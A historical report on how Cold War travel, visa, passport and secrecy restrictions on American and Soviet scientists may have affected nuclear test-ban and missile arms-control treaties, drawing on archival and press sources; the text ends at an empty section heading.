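# Cold War restrictions on contact between scientists and their effect on arms control

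## Background: scientists, rival blocs and the treaties at issue

From the late 1940s to the late 1980s the Soviet Union and the United States controlled whom their scientists could meet, where they could travel and what they could publish. A Soviet physicist who wanted to attend a conference abroad needed approval from party and security bodies to leave the country. If he got it, the American government could still refuse him a visa. American physicists travelled more easily, but much of what they knew about nuclear weapons was legally classed as Restricted Data, which stays secret unless the government officially releases it. In this report, a "contact restriction" is any rule that limits travel, meetings, correspondence or publication between scientists of rival states.

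Over the same decades, the two governments negotiated over nuclear tests and missiles, and some of their scientists kept talking to each other despite the restrictions. They met at official conferences, on exchange visits between academies, and at Pugwash, a series of private international conferences of scientists on arms control that began in 1957. Unofficial policy talks between well-connected people from rival states later became known as Track II. The question is whether the restrictions delayed or weakened the arms treaties.

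### Why arms control needed scientists

A government that gives up a weapon wants to check that its rival has done the same. Diplomats call the means of checking verification, and physics limits how well it can work, even when both sides act in good faith.

Nuclear testing is the clearest case. A test in the open air releases radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but a test deep underground may give no outward sign except a tremor like those earthquakes cause. Negotiators of a comprehensive test ban, which would prohibit all tests, including those underground, therefore had to know how small an explosion a seismograph could detect and how often earthquakes would be mistaken for explosions.

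In July and August 1958 governments from both blocs sent specialists to Geneva to work this out, at a meeting known as the Conference of Experts. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a paper that the CIA released decades later, described it as in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts proposed a network of 170 to 180 control posts, or staffed monitoring stations, about ten of them on ships, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* of that August. They also conceded that the network would leave doubtful cases. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, quoted their estimate: each year between 20 and 100 earthquakes on the continents would give the same seismic signals as a deep underground explosion of about five kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

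Doubtful cases would require an on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where they suspect a violation. The smaller the explosion negotiators want to detect, the more earthquakes resemble it, and the more inspections they have to request. Two delegations that rely on different seismology will therefore demand different numbers of inspections, and each may well see the other's number as a sign of bad faith.

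Many of the people who could have supplied the facts were not free to share them. A seismologist can judge the size of an explosion from its tremor only by comparing it with explosions of known size, and the governments that set off the explosions decided what to disclose. Outsiders could sometimes work out what a government withheld. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, describes one case in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001). He analysed the fallout that an American hydrogen bomb had dropped on a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and deduced that the new weapon had three stages and produced enormous fallout, which the American authorities were then trying to conceal. Few people had the training to do this, and such analysis was a poor substitute for getting the information directly from the scientists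 who had it.

Missiles raised different problems. Satellites can photograph missile silos, so a state can check limits on silos by national technical means, which is its own monitoring from outside the other state's territory, with satellites or seismic stations. This doesn't require either state to admit foreign scientists. But limiting missile defences still requires deciding which radars and interceptors count as one, and persuading a government that it is safer without one.

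### The agreements

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground if no radioactive debris spread beyond the testing state's territory. Talks had begun in May 1955, and the National Archives, in *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, attribute the eight years they took to "complex technical problems of verification", deep differences over security and swings in East–West relations.

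The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972, limited defences against incoming ballistic missiles. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, each side could keep two defended areas with at most 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* also forbids each party to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or to hide things from them.

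**SALT.** The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks ran from 1969 to 1979 and in 1972 produced the ABM Treaty and an Interim Agreement. The Interim Agreement froze land-based missile silos at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides could go on fitting several to one missile. A second treaty, SALT II, would have capped missile launchers and heavy bombers together at 2,250 a side. President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed it in June 1979. It never entered into force, but both countries honoured its terms until 1985, according to the Ford Presidential Library's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)*.

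### Contact from the 1930s to the 1980s

The isolation of Soviet science began well before the Cold War. In *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, the historians da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov say contact peaked around 1930, when Soviet authors wrote a significant share of the papers in Germany's leading physics journals. After Hitler took power in 1933, Moscow made foreign travel much harder. By 1938 the purges and the fear of spies had stopped nearly all contact, including private letters, and only the exchange of printed journals continued more or less as before.

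The wartime alliance reopened a few channels between Soviet and foreign scientists, and in June 1945 the Soviet Academy of Sciences welcomed hundreds of foreign scientists to its jubilee. The opening lasted about two years. In 1947, after a Soviet medical delegation had visited the United States, Soviet authorities publicly accused people of espionage and of trading state secrets. Scientists could still apply to attend conferences abroad, but according to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, approval almost always came after the deadline. At the lowest point, in 1951, the Soviet Union belonged to only two international scientific unions, those for astronomy and chemistry.

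Within a week of Stalin's death in March 1953, the Academy's president indicated that the Soviet Union would take part in the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of measurements of the Earth. The invitation had gone without a clear answer since the previous September. In August 1955 a large Soviet delegation attended a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. It included leading nuclear physicists, who were among the first Soviet scientists to go abroad after Stalin's death, although they had until recently lived under strict secrecy. They had themselves pressed for the opening, and da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov argue that success with the bomb had given the physicists the standing to do so.

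In January 1958 the American and Soviet governments signed an agreement on exchanges, and in 1959 their academies of sciences signed their own. The 1958 agreement fixed the length of visits, the number of delegates and even the cities they could visit, as the Russian International Affairs Council notes. Political events could also interrupt exchanges at short notice. According to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, the Soviet government expelled six Western exchange participants in the summer of 1960, during the trial of the American pilot whose U-2 spy plane it had shot down. In 1967–68, unsettled by the reform movement in Czechoslovakia, it let an exchange with the American Atomic Energy Commission lapse for two years.

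Détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s, brought eleven more agreements on science and technology. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the academies' own programme shrank from 167 person-months of visits in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 by the early 1980s. Relations between the governments had worsened by then, but the Council attributes the fall to budget cuts at the American agency that paid for the visits.

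The chill in relations disrupted scientific contact, but only partly. In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, to the city of Gorky. In February the American academy suspended joint symposia, workshops and new initiatives, and the suspension lasted until 1985. Individual visits continued, because the academy left them to each scientist's conscience. Planning also continued for a new series of closed meetings on arms control, the subject on which a break might have done the most harm. The first of these meetings took place in January 1982.

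The academy restored the full programme in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power, partly because its links to the Soviet academy had become too weak to offer any hope of helping persecuted colleagues. A new agreement followed in 1986. According to the National Research Council, Soviet academics became significant members of government delegations at the Geneva disarmament talks under Gorbachev.

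### How a restriction could hurt an agreement, or help it

If scientists on one side know something about detection that the other side doesn't, and the rules keep them apart, negotiators may settle for a weaker ban than the physics allows. This is the most obvious way a contact restriction can do harm, but lifting it does not guarantee that the two sides will share what they know. In the late 1980s American specialists attended a virology workshop with Soviet colleagues and were disappointed by the standard of the work. A few years later they learned that a large part of the Soviet biological establishment had stayed away. That part belonged to Biopreparat, a complex of institutes that served the Soviet defence effort. The National Research Council notes that some of those institutes had exactly the skills under discussion.

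Restrictions on contact could also keep an argument from spreading. The argument against missile defences takes some explaining, because shooting down incoming missiles seems purely protective. If one side builds a defence, the other will build more missiles to get through it, and both will end up with larger arsenals and no more safety. The preamble to the ABM Treaty relies on this reasoning when it calls limits on defences a "substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Influential people in both capitals had to come to believe it. Keeping Soviet planners away from Americans who already held this view may have delayed its acceptance by years if the planners needed to hear it from someone, but made little difference to its spread if they would have reached it themselves.

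Scientists who know each other also have a better chance of judging a government's intent. A government that refuses to admit inspectors may be hiding tests or may be afraid of spies, and from a distance the two look the same. Rotblat thought the first Pugwash meeting would probably break up in disagreement. It did not, and he gives much of the credit to the participants' already knowing one another, in person or through each other's research papers. He may be biased as one of the organisers, but his explanation is plausible, and a ban on letters and travel would make such familiarity harder to develop.

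Restrictions might also help arms control by limiting leaks. A treaty that freezes forces at a given level rests on the assumption that neither side is about to jump ahead with a stolen design, and a government may find it easier to sign if it is confident that its secrets are safe. In 1982, however, a panel under Dale Corson of Cornell University found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it of military use, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for an insignificant part. According to the National Research Council, the panel also found that Moscow had sometimes assigned exchange visitors to gather information.

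Restrictions might also deny the rival a platform for propaganda. In 1960 the Soviet government planned a world congress on disarmament in Moscow and asked Pugwash to send delegates. Rotblat opposed this because he expected the congress to be a propaganda exercise that would discredit Pugwash in the West, and his view prevailed. By Rotblat's account, Alexander Topchiev, the Soviet scientist who had presented the request, afterwards took him aside and thanked him. The worry about propaganda was reasonable, but in this case the scientists dealt with it themselves, without the need for visa restrictions.

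The effects of these restrictions are hard to isolate because governments often cut contact when relations were already bad, and bad relations alone can prevent a treaty. Within about three months in the winter of 1979–80, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside, Moscow exiled Sakharov and the American academy suspended its workshops. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* links Carter's request to the invasion. The suspension of the workshops cannot have caused the request because it came later. Timing also makes it hard to judge the effects of cooperation when relations were good. Henry Kissinger, the American statesman most associated with détente, promoted scientific cooperation as a centrepiece of better relations in the same years that produced the ABM Treaty, but the timing alone does not show that either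 led to the other.

### What the evidence can show

Administrative records, such as visa files and the decisions of Soviet party bodies, are the best source on who applied to travel, who was refused and what reason officials recorded. Refusal rates calculated from them can mislead, however. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* reports that from 1958 through 1974 the Soviet side turned down one in seven of the junior scholars nominated by the main American exchange programme and one in nine of the senior ones. But only about a tenth of the American participants were scientists; most studied subjects like history, government and literature, which Soviet officials found sensitive for reasons of their own. The figures, though reliable, are therefore limited evidence about physicists. The files also cannot show what a refused physicist would have said at the meeting he missed.

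Intelligence assessments show what a government believed it was losing, which largely explains why it imposed limits. They are a weaker measure of what it actually lost, because the agencies that wrote them were responsible for finding spies and could count only those they found. Conference records show what experts from both sides accepted on a given date and on what data, so a reader can look for gaps left by secrecy. They usually do not show why a government then took or ignored the experts' advice.

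To trace how an idea from a meeting reached someone in power, historians need letters, diaries, government archives and interviews. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse 2020), a collection on the early years of Pugwash, draws on Soviet party and academy archives and the private papers of scientists such as Rotblat. Documents from the time deserve more trust than recollections. Rotblat published his account 44 years after the first conference. Negotiators' memoirs were also written long after the events, by people with careers to defend.

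Field experiments, in which scientists take instruments onto the rival's territory, come closest to a clean test of the first route, because they show what outsiders could measure only after contact. Statistical studies have far larger samples, since they count papers and citations before and after a cut in contact, but they measure effects on research, and linking those effects to a treaty requires a further argument.

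Only comparing cases addresses treaties directly, because it compares agreements reached under tight limits on contact between scientists with those reached under loose limits. There are few agreements to compare, and the limits usually loosened when political tensions eased, so researchers also need the other kinds of evidence to tell whether increased contact or improved politics led to an agreement.

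## American laws and visa records: who was kept out

The Internal Security Act of 1950 and the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 determined whether a foreign scientist could visit the United States in the 1950s. Senator Pat McCarran of Nevada sponsored both, Congress passed both over President Truman's veto, and people at the time called each of them "the McCarran Act". Most of the scientists known to have had trouble under these laws came from friendly countries, which limits what their cases can show about arms control.

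### How an application ran out of time

An immigration law of 1918 already excluded foreigners who favoured overthrowing the American government by force or belonged to an organisation that did. The 1950 Act widened the political grounds for exclusion. In *Visas for Visiting Scientists*, a letter that Physics Today printed in February 1952, Robinson complained that the Act kept out anyone who had joined a "Communist-front" organisation, even people who had joined to oppose the Communists inside it.

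The 1952 Act kept these exclusions but still allowed the Attorney General to admit an excluded person for a limited period on the State Department's recommendation. The magazine's editors explained beneath Robinson's letter that the department would recommend this only if it judged the visit to be in the national interest. Robinson thought this might work for a scientist who was eminent enough and could wait about six months.

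The procedure was slow even for people who eventually got their visas. *Science and Communication*, an article the American Institute of Physics published in June 1952, describes the steps. The applicant swore to a list of every organisation, address and professional connection he had had in the past fifteen years. The consul questioned him, often closely, about his associations and political opinions, and in most cases then sent the file to Washington, where it joined a growing backlog. Successful applicants typically waited between four months and more than a year. Because organisers seldom sent invitations more than six months ahead, a visa could arrive too late for the scientist to attend the meeting.

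Consuls had good reason to pass the file on. According to the January 1952 issue of the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter*, anyone who knowingly helped an excludable foreigner get a visa committed a felony punishable by a $5,000 fine, five years in prison or both. Consuls also had their careers to think of, and Time's *McCarran Curtain* summed up their position as "a no is safer than a yes". If a consul let in a scientist who turned out to have had brief contact with Communism decades earlier, he might face public denunciation, whereas a refusal or a delay did him no harm.

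Edward Shils, a social scientist at the University of Chicago, also advised the RAND Corporation on secret work for the Air Force. Time quoted him as writing that some distinguished Europeans received their visas only after their meetings had taken place or their teaching posts had lapsed. The Federation of American Scientists passed on a rumour in Washington that the State Department was deliberately holding up prominent scientists to provoke enough indignation to make Congress change the law.

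### Counting the cases

In October 1951 the Federation, an association of scientists concerned with public policy, set up a four-member committee to find out how serious the visa problem was. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented its first formal report the following May. In an estimate that has often been repeated, the committee reported that "it seems that at least 50 percent" of the foreign scientists who wanted to enter the country "meet some difficulties". That figure includes scientists whose visas came late as well as those who never got one, so it is not a refusal rate.

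The committee had about sixty cases of visas refused or indefinitely delayed, and it guessed that the true number was at least three times as large. Some of its information came from a questionnaire that the Federation had mailed to its members in December 1951. The early replies described 22 unpublished cases. Three were passport refusals to Americans, and the rest were visa problems, which the members attributed to such things as relatives behind the Iron Curtain. Other evidence came in letters from colleagues abroad. Neither source gives the total number of applicants, so the percentage refused or delayed can't be calculated.

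The French figure is even less reliable. The committee thought that up to 70 percent of French applicants might have difficulties; its preliminary version, in the April 1952 issue of the Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter*, said about three quarters. The committee also believed that about 70 percent of French scientists were or had been members of the Association des Travailleurs Scientifiques, a scientists' organisation. Its members almost never got visas, probably because the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist, had been its president for a year after the war. The committee may have largely reused its estimate of membership as its estimate of visa difficulties.

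The share of guests who had difficulty getting visas is probably too high, because scientists whose guests arrived on time had little reason to fill in a questionnaire about visas. The number of people kept out is probably too low, because the committee could count only cases that somebody reported. It also missed the scientists whom nobody invited. American hosts rarely invited Europeans who had expressed sympathy for the radical left, since everyone assumed that they would be refused visas.

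In October 1952 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a special issue on American visa restrictions, with 26 case histories. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher in Britain, could not take up a teaching post at Chicago, although he had been one of Europe's most active anti-Communists for twenty years. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb project, did not get a visa. The French physicist Louis Leprince-Ringuet had already told the Federation of American Scientists that Marguerite Perey, who discovered the element francium, had been unable to make her trip the year before.

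The editors chose these cases to persuade, so they should not be treated as a representative sample. Sources from the time also differ on what the 26 cases were. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that 26 famous scientists "were denied visas", while the October issue of the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1952) called them 26 cases of visa "difficulties". The State Department promised a thorough study of all 26 and gave the job to its Visa Division, the office whose work the Bulletin was attacking.

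After a trip to Europe that autumn, Weisskopf told the Federation that visa decisions were coming faster and the questioning had become more dignified, though many applicants were still refused. He gave much of the credit for the improvement to State Department officials and the new science attachés at American embassies. He later wrote in the Bulletin, as Time reported, that there were fewer refusals but also considerably fewer applications, because many scientists no longer thought a visit worth the trouble. The fall in refusals may therefore overstate the improvement. The International Congress of Genetics, with the United States in mind, asked that its next meeting not be held in any country likely to turn scientists away for their politics or birthplace.

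### What the government was afraid of

The fear of spies was well founded. In 1946 a British court convicted Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed secrets to Soviet intelligence while working on the wartime atomic project in Canada. In January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom Britain had sent to Los Alamos, confessed to giving the Soviet Union information about the bomb. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born veteran of the Canadian project, disappeared to the Soviet Union that September, the same month the Internal Security Act became law. Fuchs had been a member of the German Communist Party, so an official who asked about past associations and took the answers seriously might have stopped him.

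But the same question also stopped most of the scientists in France, if the Federation's membership figure is roughly right. Fuchs, moreover, came as a cleared member of an allied government's team, not as a conference guest. In January 1953 John Van Vleck, the retiring president of the American Physical Society, made a related objection, which Uilman reported for the Harvard student newspaper in *McCarran Act Hits Science, Van Vleck Tells Physicists*. Van Vleck argued that the visa policy had added nothing to security because the meetings in question were open. A country that guards trivial information as closely as its secrets will also lose more of the secrets. Van Vleck was right about the lectures, but a visitor to an open meeting can also get to know people who hold secrets.

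Some of the public sided with the government, including a reader of Chemical & Engineering News who wrote that the intelligence services had become "less naive" and that Europe was five years behind in any case. In July 1953 Charles Gubser, a California congressman, introduced resolutions that would have required prompt visa decisions and set up a review board that included scientists, according to Physics Today's *Foreign Scientists* (1953). According to the National Academies, the 1952 Act, with later amendments, has remained the main body of American visa law.

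### Passports for Americans

Americans could also have trouble leaving. According to Lewis (2022), in *Kent v. Dulles*, the State Department refused passports from 1948 to Communists, their sympathisers and people it considered security risks. The 1952 Act made it illegal for citizens to leave without a passport during a declared national emergency, and one was in force at the time.

The best-known scientist affected by this policy was Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology. In the spring of 1952 he was to be the first speaker at a London conference on his own discoveries, but the Department refused to give him a passport. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled that officials gave as one reason that his anti-Communist statements "haven't been strong enough". He received a limited passport in July 1952.

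The next time he applied to travel, delay had the same effect as refusal. Pauling (1954) described what happened in a letter to the Secretary of State. In September 1953 he applied to travel to India and other countries, and in that application and two more letters he offered any further information the State Department wanted. Nobody replied. On 15 December, the day of his flight from Los Angeles, a caller from Washington told him there would be no decision in time, and he cancelled lectures in Athens.

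A week later an official in New York told him that the answer was no and that he could appeal, so he cancelled his lectures in Jerusalem as well. His lawyer then heard that the refusal was only tentative and that he could not appeal after all. On 29 December officials finally told him what the allegations were, and he answered them in an affidavit the next day. The main purpose of the trip was to attend the Indian Science Congress, which opened on 2 January. He gave up when the Department told him that it would take no action before 4 January.

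Ruth Shipley, who ran the passport office, later wrote to Pauling that the State Department considered his application "as having been withdrawn". This account comes from Pauling, who was angry, but he quotes her letter and was writing to the Department, which could check his account against its own correspondence. A count of formal refusals would leave out this case. After Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, he was able to travel to Stockholm for the ceremony.

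On 16 June 1958, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four in *Kent v. Dulles* that Congress had never authorised the Secretary of State to withhold passports because of a citizen's beliefs or associations. The case concerned Rockwell Kent, an artist who wanted to attend a meeting of the World Council of Peace in Helsinki and had refused to swear whether he had ever been a Communist. The Court called travel part of the liberty that the Constitution protects, but left open how far Congress itself might restrict it. On the same day, it applied the ruling to a physicist in *Dayton v. Dulles*. In 1964, the Court struck down the 1950 Act's separate passport ban on members of registered Communist organisations.

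### Restricted Data

Publication came under a different law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data, which took in all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the material that fuels them, and on using that material for power. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge, could release whatever it judged safe to publish. Ordinarily a document becomes secret when an official classifies it. Restricted Data was secret from the start, even if a scientist had worked it out with no access to government files. The 1954 Act kept the category while it opened nuclear power to private companies and allowed wider exchange with allies. (The fights of the 1980s were over papers that were not classified at all.)

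The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted the sharing of nuclear information even with allies. Congress loosened it slightly in 1951, but Canada's atomic energy chief still complained of a "one-way flow" of information. The Harvard Crimson's *Uranium Curtain* (1953) pointed out that allies were spending money to repeat work Americans had done years before. The government worried that whatever it told allies would leak to Moscow, a possibility it could hardly dismiss after Alan Nunn May and Klaus Fuchs had passed atomic secrets to the Soviets.

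Secrecy also made inspection harder to study. During the war, each physicist or engineer had learned only what his own job required. Scientists complained afterwards that nobody could combine this knowledge to judge whether international inspection of atomic plants was technically feasible.

### Friends, neutrals and Soviet scientists

The scientists named in the 1952 protests were French, British or Australian. Soviet scientists are missing from the counts, most likely because their own government let so few of them apply. Keeping Polanyi out of Chicago was a loss to Chicago and gave Europeans a reason to think the two superpowers were much alike, but it did not stop American and Soviet physicists from discussing how to detect a bomb test.

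The 1952 Act directly affected Soviet visitors because it required most foreigners to give fingerprints, which the Soviet government would not let its citizens do. In 1957, the year before the two governments signed their exchange agreement, Congress allowed officials to waive the requirement. Passport refusals could also have kept Americans from meeting Soviet colleagues in third countries, but the engagements Pauling missed in London, Athens, Jerusalem and India were not East–West talks on arms.

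The timing is also evidence against a large effect. The worst visa delays on record came in 1951 and 1952, three years or more before the test-ban talks began, and *Kent v. Dulles* was decided shortly before the Conference of Experts met in Geneva. The Restricted Data rules are more likely to have had a large effect. They applied to Soviet scientists as much as to anyone else, stayed in force through the negotiation of every treaty at issue, and let the Atomic Energy Commission withhold the explosion sizes that seismologists in both California and Moscow needed.

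## Soviet party archives and travellers' accounts: who was let out

In 1957 the Soviet government applied for British visas on behalf of 117 tourists, and Britain granted all of them. According to Hansard (1958), the record of British parliamentary debates, a Home Office minister explained that Soviet citizens had to apply through their own authorities. The Soviet government had therefore selected the applicants before Western officials saw their names, so a Soviet scientist first had to get exit permission from his own government.

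### Who decided

Just after the war, these controls were easy to get around. The historians Orlov and Popov (2016) cite a party memorandum in *Skvoz' "zheleznyi zanaves"* ("Through the Iron Curtain"), their study of Soviet tourism abroad. Of 27,760 people who had left the country within a year, 9,827 had gone without the approval of the Central Committee's Commission on Travel Abroad. Some had used police passes or military travel orders, and nearly half had gone to Germany.

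The rules tightened in 1947. That May, *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State* (Durbrow, 1947), a telegram from the American embassy in Moscow, reported that the exit-visa office was not considering applications from private citizens. Durbrow suspected a high-level decision. On 25 June the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, adopted a resolution on exit from and entry to the Soviet Union. The Commission ceased to exist that month, and in November a bureau attached to the country's combined intelligence service took over. Viktor Abakumov, the minister of state security, considered this bureau practically powerless.

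In May 1949 the Politburo revived the Commission under Mikhail Suslov, a secretary of the Central Committee. Its job was to check the "political reliability" of people travelling on official business, and its decisions bound even Abakumov's ministry. The Commission lasted until August 1991, apart from a gap between 1962 and 1967, when a Central Committee department did its work.

Each scientific delegation also needed approval as a whole. In March 1955 the party leadership broadly accepted the year's plans for exchanging delegations, including those of the Academy of Sciences, but insisted that the Central Committee still consider each delegation separately.

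### One application, step by step

Orlov and Popov describe the procedure in most detail for tourists. The procedure for scientists on official trips was somewhat different, but it also required a party interview, a security check and a decision in Moscow.

To choose participants for the university exchange with the United States, the Soviet Ministry of Higher Education seems to have first asked faculties for names in the fields the government wanted to build up, and then selected from them. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* reports that several participants said they had never applied and that the ministry had nominated them without their knowledge.

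The workplace then wrote a character reference, which its director, party secretary and trade-union chairman signed. It covered the applicant's politics, discipline and private life. One woman recalled that she had wanted to visit France in 1981 but could go only to Czechoslovakia because she was divorced.

The next step was an interview at the district party committee. Alexander Grin, a Soviet scientist, told Centropa, an oral-history project, that the commission asked him "idiotic questions" about scientific communism and whether he knew the words of the national anthem.

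Meanwhile the KGB checked the applicant. Its regional office was supposed to report on a prospective tourist within ten days. Damaging information often came from anonymous letters by colleagues or acquaintances. A regional party commission, which typically included the local KGB chief, then decided whether a tourist could go, and approval by the Commission in Moscow was largely a formality. For a scientist's official trip, the Academy could apply to the Central Committee itself.

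Successful applicants were briefed by officials on how to behave, and for capitalist countries they had to promise in writing to follow the rules. Grin's instructions were to walk only in groups of three or more and not to make soup in the hotel sink. (Soviet performers on tour did this to save their foreign currency for clothes and presents.)

By the 1980s trade-union organisers wanted the paperwork for a tour of a capitalist country six months in advance. If a scientist's paperwork took as long, an invitation that arrived five months before a conference came too late.

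The last step was a report after the trip. Tourist group leaders had to describe meetings with local people and any misconduct by group members. Groups of specialists usually filled their reports with technical information.

Scientists could lose the right to travel because of what other people reported about them. At a conference in Germany, colleagues elected Grin chairman of an international working group. He needed the Central Committee's permission to accept but could not tell his colleagues this, so he pretended to be reluctant. The interpreter, who he says was a KGB informer, reported that he had refused "indistinctly", and he lost the right to travel for about six years.

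Grin's former supervisor got his travel ban lifted. The supervisor worked in the Academy's presidium and chaired the commission that allocated its flats, which gave him considerable influence during a housing shortage. He pressed the Academy's foreign department, and its KGB representatives arranged for Grin to travel again. Grin may be wrong about what the interpreter wrote, since he does not say how he found out. But the security objection cannot have been very serious if his supervisor could get the ban lifted this way.

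### What the numbers leave out

The Commission reviewed 95,991 applications in 1957, according to its annual report. This total covers all kinds of citizens and includes some people who wanted to enter the Soviet Union, such as 3,745 in one group of 28,128 applicants. It doesn't separate the Academy's scientists from everyone else, so it doesn't show how often physicists were refused.

Refusal rates at the end of the process understate how many applicants were turned down, because workplaces, district committees and the KGB had already removed an unknown number. In 1972 the regional party commission in Crimea considered 2,609 would-be tourists and refused 26, or one per cent.

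The closest thing to a figure for scientists comes from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist and dissident, whose estimates are cited in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*. He thought that only a fifth of foreign invitations reached the scholar's institute, and that the authorities granted one or two of every twenty applications to attend international congresses. He said most permissions went to senior administrators. Medvedev had been badly treated and could not see the Commission's files, so his numbers are rough guesses. They are still compatible with Crimea's one per cent, because most of the losses he describes happened before any final vote.

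In 1965 the Soviet medical authorities declined Medvedev's invitation to a congress in Vienna, citing "extreme over-pressure of work". The next year the health ministry asked him to turn down a prestigious lecture in London. He refused, so the director of his institute turned it down for him. The invitation came again through Vladimir Kirillin, the head of the State Committee on Science and Technology, who denounced Medvedev for his foreign contacts. Kirillin then went to Britain himself, accepted an honorary degree from Oxford and called for closer scientific links.

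The organisers in Vienna would have heard only that Medvedev was busy. Party files are good evidence of what officials decided in the cases that reached them, but they can miss invitations that an institute or ministry quietly declined. Recollections cover more of these invitations, although they come disproportionately from people with a grievance or a good story to tell.

### Barred for what they knew

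Access to secrets was a common reason for refusing permission to travel, and it could outweigh a good travel record. On 31 December 1974 Vladimir Kotelnikov, a vice-president of the Academy, asked the Central Committee to let V. B. Librovich attend a ten-day aerospace conference trip to Pasadena, California. Librovich was a party member and deputy director of the Academy's Institute for Problems in Mechanics. He had already been to three conferences abroad, including one in the United States in 1969.

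The KGB objected that he was "widely informed" about state secrets. Orlov and Popov found in the party archive that the Academy tried to resolve the matter through two Central Committee departments, failed, and withdrew its request. A count of formal refusals could miss this case, as it could Pauling's passport application.

An American physicist bound by the Restricted Data rules could still attend a conference and avoid certain subjects, whereas Librovich had to stay at home. The Soviet practice of keeping scientists at home was potentially worse for arms control, because the people who knew most about nuclear explosions were also the most likely to know secrets. However, the nuclear physicists' trip to Geneva in 1955 suggests that the leadership could overrule objections to travel when it wanted expertise abroad.

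Sakharov was the most famous scientist in this position. He had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and in 1975 the authorities cited his knowledge of secrets when they refused to let him collect the Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo. His exile in Gorky ended in 1986, but it was autumn 1988 before the government tentatively agreed to let him attend a meeting in Washington that November, according to TIME. He did know real secrets, but they were decades old by then, and his criticism of the government is a more convincing reason for such a long ban.

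### Polikanov and CERN

Sergei Polikanov's family was the central issue in his case. Polikanov, a nuclear physicist and Lenin Prize winner, headed a department at the international nuclear research institute in Dubna, near Moscow. In the early 1970s he was invited to do experiments at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory in Geneva, and both laboratories supported the plan. His story appears in *Right to Leave, September 1977-November 1978* (1978), an issue of the Chronicle of Current Events, a bulletin that Soviet dissidents produced and circulated themselves.

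In the autumn of 1975 Polikanov began the paperwork for a year in Switzerland with his wife and daughter. Officials told him early in 1976 that he could go, but only alone. He refused, and that summer he complained to Suslov that arguments unrelated to science were deciding questions of scientific cooperation.

Officials probably wanted the scientist's family at home as a guarantee that he would return. This restriction was common. No Soviet participant on the main university exchange between 1958 and 1975 brought a husband or wife for the whole stay. There were exceptions, such as the seven Soviet high-energy physicists who arrived with their wives in January 1972 for several months of experiments at the National Accelerator Laboratory in the United States.

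In September 1977 the head of the Soviet atomic energy committee warned Polikanov not to "become a dissident". Two months later Polikanov told Western journalists why he could not go to CERN. The Academy's party committee sent Bruno Pontecorvo, the physicist who had disappeared to the Soviet Union in 1950, to change his mind. In February 1978 a party meeting at Polikanov's laboratory expelled him from the party. The administration cancelled his lectures, broke up his section and forbade him to visit Moscow without written permission.

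Polikanov joined the Moscow Helsinki Group, which monitored human rights, and asked to emigrate. The institute dismissed him in September, and he left with his family on 10 October 1978. The Chronicle's account is sympathetic to him, but it was written within months of the events and gives names and dates that others could check. Officials had approved Polikanov's visit to CERN on paper, so a count of refusals would also miss him. The cancelled experiments were unrelated to weapons.

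### Sending papers abroad

A scientist who could not travel could still hope to publish abroad, but this also required clearance. A commission at the scientist's institute had to certify that the manuscript contained nothing secret, and the state censors had to approve it. These controls long predated the Cold War, but the authorities made them much more frightening in 1947.

In June 1947 the USSR Council of Ministers' *List of Information Comprising State Secrets* set out what people could be prosecuted for disclosing. The military part covered the organisation, size and location of the armed forces and their institutions. On a strict reading, a scientist at a military institute could commit a crime by telling a foreign colleague how many people worked there.

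In July the Central Committee sent party organisations a closed letter about two medical researchers, Nina Kliueva and Grigory Roskin. Their manuscript on a cancer treatment had reached American scientists during the medical delegation's visit to the United States. In *Kiri ütleb, et peab tuginema vene teadusele…*, a study accompanying the text of the letter, Tannberg considers it a key source on postwar Soviet domestic politics. Cancer research has no obvious military use, so the letter showed scientists in every field that sharing unpublished work with foreigners was dangerous.

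### Travelling as a delegation

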